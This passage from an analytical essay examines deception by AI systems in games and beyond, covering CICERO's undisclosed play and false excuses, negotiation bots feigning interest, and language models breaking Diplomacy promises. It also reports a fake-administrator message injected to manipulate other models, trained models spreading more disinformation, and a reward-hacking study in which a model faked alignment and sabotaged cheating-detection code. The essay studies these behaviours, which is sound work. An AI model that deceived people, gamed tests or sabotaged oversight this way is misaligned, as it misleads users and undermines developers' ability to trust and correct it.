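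The philosopher Sissela Bok, who wrote an influential book on lying, drew the moral conclusion from this dependence that a liar is a free rider, who relies on other people's honesty without contributing any. As Fullinwider explains her argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, a lie benefits the liar only if people believe it, and they believe it because most others tell the truth.

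The charge is weaker in Diplomacy. A false promise does use up trust that other players have built, but the player who makes it accepts that they may make false promises to her, so she isn't claiming an exemption for herself.

### Whether agreeing to the rules is enough

The best-known argument from game rules comes from "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 essay by Albert Carr, an economist and consultant. In passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he says that bluffing in poker "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" and that it is "right and proper" to bluff a friend out of a good hand. He doesn't deny that the bluff deceives the friend. He then argues that business is a game too. Chicago Booth's *Is Lying Part of Business?* quotes his warning that an executive who refuses to bluff is "ignoring opportunities permitted under the rules".

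Carr's critics mostly object to his extending the argument from poker to business. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, argues that lying in a business negotiation is no less wrong than lying anywhere else. *The Moral Poker Face* rejects a similar attempt to justify bluffing in everyday life, because people outside a game don't know that bluffing is part of what they are doing. Neither objection has much force against a poker bluff, a Stratego chase or a Diplomacy lie between experienced players, who know what their opponents are allowed to do and can decline to play.

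Another criticism does apply to Diplomacy. Dees and Cramton (1991) argue in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* that moral obligations rest on trust that others will follow the same rules, and weaken when people have no grounds for that trust. Strangers on the first turn of a Diplomacy game have few grounds for it. Two allies who have kept every agreement for six turns have more, so a lie between them would be more serious than a lie between strangers, even though the rules permit both.

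A lie passes Bok's own test if reasonable people who knew about it would accept the reasons for it, even when they imagine being lied to. The rules "we may all lie about our plans" and "we may all bluff" pass easily, because players can agree to them openly before the first turn and still enjoy the game. Fullinwider adds that liars are poor judges of their own excuses, so they should consult people unlike themselves where they can.

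Some players never really agree to this. Someone might join a Diplomacy game while announcing that lying is wrong and that nobody may lie to him. He has refused consent, but he would still have little ground to complain if someone lied to him, because he knew the risk and could have stayed away. Either way, the defence depends on players knowing that others may lie to them.

### What CICERO's opponents had agreed to

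The people who played CICERO in Meta's 2022 league knew that an opponent might lie about a move, but Meta's team did not tell them that an opponent in their particular game was a machine.

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not warning players about CICERO. They wanted to find out how well it could pass as human under those conditions. They also thought disclosure would make the evaluation unfair, because players would try to identify the program and then be biased for or against working with it. In the team's earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to find the program to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

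A later result supports the second reason. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, players who knew about the bots lied to CICERO more often than to each other. But it also weakens the claim that the 2022 players had consented. If knowing about a machine changes how people play, those players would probably have wanted to know before agreeing to play against one.

webDiplomacy, the website that hosted the games, did tell users that it took part in AI research and that they could play against AI agents in certain game modes. This gave users some warning, but telling them was not the same as getting their agreement. A user who read this could also reasonably have concluded that the other games had only human players, in which case the notice would have reinforced the false belief.

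Researchers often face this difficulty. In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke argues that deceiving subjects is incompatible with the usual standard of informed consent, and proposes a form of indirect consent instead. The Diplomacy site could have asked members in advance whether they would accept undisclosed programs in some of their games. Those who agreed would have chosen to take part, and the test would still have been blind because they would not have known which games included programs.

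Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* allows researchers to withhold important facts until afterwards if knowing them might change the responses being studied. Meta's second reason fits this well. *Deceiving subjects* (2005), an article for the boards that review such research, says subjects should then get a full explanation and a chance to withdraw.

After the experiments, Meta's team told all the participants that they had played against an AI agent, asked for permission to publish their conversations, and gave them ways to contact the researchers. This was a real debriefing, but a player who met CICERO on the first day of the league would have waited at least 55 days for it. Brown and colleagues do not mention offering to remove a player's games from the results. Because the team asked for permission to publish after the games, that permission does not count as consent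 to playing against a machine.

The players probably lost little more than a few hours and some league points. But the document that explains why the bot wasn't disclosed to them also lists mandatory disclosure of bots, in commercial and political uses, as a possible safeguard against manipulation.

### The phone call and the experimenters

CICERO's claim to have been on the phone is harder to count as part of the game than a false promise. Diplomacy players may talk about anything, and they often treat silence as a sign of a coming attack, so a person who invented a phone call to reassure an ally would be using an ordinary tactic. But CICERO's answer also supported the belief that it was a person, and Diplomacy players do not agree to be misled about that.

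By joining an anonymous game, the players arguably accepted not knowing which person they were playing, whether a beginner or a world champion. That acceptance does not cover a false belief that the opponent is a person.

CICERO is a poor candidate for the deceiver here, because it had no true explanation of its silence to hide. Meta's team knew that CICERO was a program and was testing, in part, whether it could pass as human. The team did not write the excuse about a girlfriend, and it had tried to stop CICERO from inventing personal details. But it trained CICERO to write like a person and did not tell players that CICERO was a program, a fact that would have made the excuse implausible. The team was therefore mainly responsible for the players' belief that they were dealing with a human.

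Responsibility for false promises is divided differently. The team tried to make CICERO's messages match its plans, and the players had accepted that any opponent might break an agreement. But the players judged that risk from their experience with people, and nobody had told them that an ally might be a program that planned again after almost every message.

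## Whether rewarding victory produces deception

Nobody programmed Libratus to bluff, and Meta's team tried to stop CICERO from lying, yet both programs misled people and won. Peter Park's general explanation is that AI systems deceive because deception turned out to be the best way to do well at their training task. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. Some games reward players for causing false beliefs.
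2. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward.
3. So programs that become strong at these games deceive.
4. The same happens to AI systems trained to succeed outside games.

Poker fits the first three steps well if a bluff counts as deception, because bluffing is part of equilibrium play and AIs learn it through self-play. Games in which players talk are a harder case, because a player who lies can lose an ally, and because the part of CICERO that wrote its messages was never rewarded for winning.

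### When a lie pays

In 1944 the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy. Economists find this kind of trick hard to explain. Crawford (2001) points out in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that standard game theory assumes players have rational expectations, which means they are right on average about how others behave. A general who knows that the enemy's announcements are worthless will ignore them, so nobody gains by making false ones.

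*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) allows some players to be less than fully rational. In some cases, the rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves, while in other cases their strategies protect everyone, including players who would believe a lie.

A simplified version of the problem produces both results. An attacker announces that she will strike Calais or Normandy, then strikes one of them. She scores 1 if the defender guards the wrong place and 0 otherwise. Without announcements, both sides would choose at random and she would average 1/2. Now suppose that a share f of defenders believe her announcements, while the rest know how often she lies. If she lies with probability ℓ, and ℓ is at least 1/2, she beats the believers whenever she lies. The others guard the place she did not name, so she beats them only when she tells the truth. Her average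 score is

fℓ + (1 − f)(1 − ℓ).

If 60% of defenders are believers, she should always lie, which earns her 0.6. If only 30% are, always lying earns 0.3, and she does best by lying half the time, which earns her 0.5 on average. If she lied less often than that, every defender could take her at her word and she would average less than 0.5. The sceptics protect the believers by making it unprofitable to lie more than half the time. An announcement that is false half the time carries no information, so the believers do no worse than if she had said nothing.

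The first step of the argument therefore depends on who the program plays against. False messages help it win against people who tend to believe them, but help much less against copies of itself that adapt to its lies.

In Diplomacy, a player who lies can also lose an ally. Suppose a lie would immediately raise the player's expected score by 0.03, and the ally's continued help would add 0.005 per turn. If the ally is sure to find out and withdraw that help, the lie is a net gain only when fewer than six turns remain. So in a game that stops on a fixed turn, a player loses less by lying near the end.

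Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, said that most elite players avoid lying because their reputations follow them from one tournament to the next and nobody wants to work with someone untrustworthy. CICERO's league was anonymous, so a player caught lying in one game could start the next without that reputation. If honesty was an advantage even there, it should be a greater advantage at tournaments.

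### Why Meta's team gave up on lying

Andrew Goff told Vice that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie" and had learned, like the best human players, that lying is a poor strategy. He reasoned that players who are told the truth about an attack will also trust a later promise not to attack. He thought admitting an attack revealed little, because the victim cannot tell whether the admission is true, a bluff or a double bluff. This fits the Calais example, in which messages between enemies carry little information. Credibility is more useful with a player who might become an ally.

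Goff also wrote that CICERO tended to put a low value on backstabbing and got "clearly better results" when it was honest and worked with allies over the long term.

Adam Lerer, another member of the team, wrote that the team abandoned deception partly because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". It could not judge how much a particular lie would damage its later cooperation with the other player. The team similarly acknowledges in its scientific paper that CICERO did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of the game.

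Goff's account suggests that honesty is simply the better strategy. Lerer's suggests only that a program does better not to lie if it can't tell which lies will seriously hurt its position. A program with better judgement might gain by lying rarely and at the right moment. DeepMind's patient deviator behaved in roughly this way, breaking its contracts only when it was in a strong position. CICERO's honesty is therefore weak evidence that stronger programs will also do better by being honest.

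Both men worked on CICERO, so their accounts are first-hand, but the team published no win rates for honest and dishonest versions against people. Emily Dinan said in the MetaAI_Official session that the team had not tried two obvious comparisons on human players: a version whose language model did not receive CICERO's plans, and a version that sent no messages. She expected people to find such programs frustrating and to recognise them quickly as machines. Goff may well have seen honest versions do better during development, but nobody outside the team can tell by how much.

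CICERO may have gained little from deception, since Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the content of its messages barely affected its results. On its page about Diplomacy, Meta AI describes building trust, negotiating and cooperating as "the only way to win", which is an overstatement. Still, honest programs can do well, as DeepMind's contract-keeping agents did.

Goff's statement that CICERO "learnt" to avoid lies is also misleading, because its developers made that choice for it. CICERO did not come to avoid lies by losing games after telling them.

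### What the reward shaped in CICERO

Reward had the most influence on CICERO's moves. Noam Brown said in the MetaAI_Official session that CICERO "always tries to maximize its own score", which gives it a reason to break an agreement when attacking would score more.

Training of this kind can make a program betray other players more than is good for it. Brown said that methods relying purely on self-play had failed to anticipate human behaviour such as retaliation. If copies of a program do not retaliate, the program learns that betraying them has few consequences. According to Vice, an early version of CICERO that had learned from games without messages was so ruthless that people in games with messages found it hard to work with. According to Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Goff described the finished program as still "ruthless in executing its strategy", but not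 in a way that annoyed people.

This qualifies the second step. Training strengthens what earns a reward against the opponents in training, which may not be what works against people.

CICERO, by contrast, learned to write messages by imitating people. If its false promise to support England followed the pattern of human plotters in the training data, the promise shows how Diplomacy players write to their victims and is only weak evidence of how reward affects a program.

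Reward affected CICERO's choice of messages indirectly. The value filter could favour a misleading message over a more revealing one, but only if the language model had already written the misleading message.

CICERO is therefore better evidence that rewarding victory produces betrayal than that it produces lies.

### Bots that learned to haggle

Meta, then called Facebook, had already built programs whose words did earn rewards. Mike Lewis, who later worked on CICERO, described them with his colleagues in *Deal or No Deal?* in 2017.

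Two negotiators had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items that added up to 10 points for the whole collection, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A program first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It then negotiated with another copy of itself, and training made messages that led to a high score more likely.

Lewis and his colleagues found many cases where their programs pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as a concession. Suppose the hat is worthless to the program. It asks for the hat and both books, and when its partner objects, it gives up the hat and keeps the books. The partner thinks the program has made a sacrifice and may offer something in return. The researchers wrote that the programs had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design".

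This is closer to the argument's second step than anything CICERO did. The program had the hat's value as an input when it asked for the hat, and training rewarded sentences that led to a good deal. The program would gain nothing from the request if its partner could see the program's values.

But people use this tactic too, and the programs began by imitating people, so they may have copied it then and kept it. The paper did not report how often the tactic appeared before and after the programs were rewarded for their scores. A jump from 2% of negotiations to 10%, for example, would have been good evidence that the reward was responsible.

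The hard bargaining also made negotiations longer. The version with reward training and the ability to look ahead averaged 7.2 turns per negotiation with people, compared with 5.3 for the version trained only to imitate people. People were also more likely to walk away from it without a deal. Like CICERO's moves, its tactics had developed against a copy that accepted them more readily than people did.

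### Language models playing Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without training on the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral Small, a much smaller model. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended no later than the game year 1925. The models had all been released by mid-2025 and received minimal instructions.

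The researchers measured reliability by tracking the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. These figures can't be compared with CICERO's much lower rate because that rate is a share of all its messages, not of its promises.

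The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understand strategy, because they keep promises that demand little of them and break those that would limit their freedom. Inaction could also explain the pattern, since a player whose units do nothing keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack or give support. The models often did nothing. With the researchers' original instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time. In the main test, the game also rejected between 6% and 14% of the models'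 orders as invalid, and a player who promises support but gets the order wrong has broken a commitment without lying.

Inaction less easily explains the broken promises in the first column, because a model usually has to attack to break a promise not to attack. Kimi K2 broke about half of these promises, which makes it the most likely of the four to have deceived. But its overall rate of broken promises is higher partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi, its overall rate would have been about 40%.

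The judging was also questionable. Three judges agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but all three were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, so they could share the same mistakes. Like the earlier count of CICERO's broken commitments, this count cannot distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Researchers could compare each promise with the model's private diary, although a model may not write down its real reasons there either.

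If stronger players deceive more, as the third step implies, the best Diplomacy players should be the most treacherous. The two highest-scoring models were Kimi K2 and OpenAI's o3. Other players regarded them very differently, and rated their relations with o3 favourably even when it had built up a large army. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, which combines survival, territory and speed of victory. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65, a gap that luck could easily explain. The researchers suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, good relations held it back, although it still finished near the top. They did not measure how often o3 broke promises.

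In a separate experiment, researchers set up a position in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Over 20 trials per method, lying and apologising worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time. Mistral Small played all the recipients, so other models might have been harder to fool. The results show that deception can work on a weak language model, but not that a model would choose to deceive without being told to.

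In the ordinary games, nobody instructed the models to lie or trained them to win at Diplomacy. Any deception came from their general training, which may well have included stories about treacherous Diplomacy players. The researchers did not test whether a model that broke promises in the game was less reliable elsewhere.

### Games with a hidden traitor

In a social-deduction game, most players try to identify a secret traitor among them. In the video game *Among Us*, crewmates do jobs on a spaceship while one or more impostors try to kill them without being caught. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who did it and vote to expel a suspect. An impostor can hardly win these discussions without misleading people.

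Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play a text version of *Among Us*. The impostors lied and blamed others without any special training in the game. Models that had been through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This gives only limited support to the argument that rewarding victory produces deception, because developers mostly use such training for other purposes, such as solving mathematics problems and writing code. The models also differed in age, size and training data. Giving a model the role of impostor is also close to asking it to lie, even though the game did not require any particular lie.

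In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a game of this kind without using examples of human discussion. A crewmate earned a reward when its message made the other crewmates more confident about who the real impostor was. Crews trained this way won twice as often as crews trained by standard reinforcement learning, and they learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence.

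In this game, the crew wins by identifying the impostor, so training for victory rewarded crewmates for messages that helped others do so. But the reward depended only on whether listeners ended up suspecting the right player. A crewmate who invented a sighting of the real impostor would get the same reward as one who reported a real sighting, so a reward for spreading true beliefs can still encourage false statements.

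Neither study tested whether playing or training on the game made a model more deceptive at other tasks.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025) tested the fourth step more directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two fairly small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers who chose between competing messages. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever of its messages the audience had preferred.

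| Task | Gain in success | Change in misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Attracting readers | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became more misleading even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. The comparison with the untrained models makes it unlikely that they had simply copied the deception from human text. Training on the audience's choices had reinforced it. The 2017 negotiation experiment lacked this before-and-after comparison.

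A 188.6% rise in disinformation means almost three times as much as before, but if one post in a hundred contained disinformation at the start, fewer than three would afterwards. The figures also measure false or misleading content, and don't show that the model favoured a claim because it was false. Customers might buy a product because they like an invented feature, and a true claim about the same feature would then sell it just as well. Researchers could check this by training the model with simulated customers who can look up the facts. If the model's success had depended on the customers' ignorance, it should stop inventing features.

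The experiment also left out the consequences of deception that Lerer said CICERO couldn't judge. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it, complain or buy from someone else the next time. Real companies face these consequences, though a seller who rarely sees the same customer twice may not face them for long. The experiment is closer to Crawford's case with many believers than to a long alliance in Diplomacy.

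El and Zou showed that competition can produce deception outside games. But they evaluated the models on the kinds of task the models were trained for, so they did not show that a model trained to sell products becomes dishonest when it does something else.

### Whether the habit carries over

Libratus can only play poker, so it could not bluff anywhere else. A language model uses the same network to play a game, write an advertisement and answer questions about a user's health, so a habit it learns in one setting could appear in another.

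The best evidence that this happens comes from programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then rewarded it for passing the tests. One trick was to make a program stop early so that the test counted as passed. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about other goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

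In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. It seems to have learned different things about itself depending on whether cheating was against the rules.

Deception in games may work similarly. Bluffing is a legitimate move in poker, and a model that learns to bluff there may not learn that it should mislead people in general. This is a guess, because this experiment didn't include training on games. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on Diplomacy and telling only one that the rules permit lying.

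An incentive to lie does not always produce a lie, either. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes a study that gave language models social dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up, and varied how much. The models became significantly more honest when they had to reason before answering. The study did not train them to win anything, so it shows how existing models respond to an incentive to lie, not how they would behave after months of being rewarded for lying.

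The sales experiment is more worrying than poker because its instructions forbade false claims. A model that learned to make them was learning to break a rule because doing so was rewarded, much like the model that learned to cheat on its coding tests without permission.
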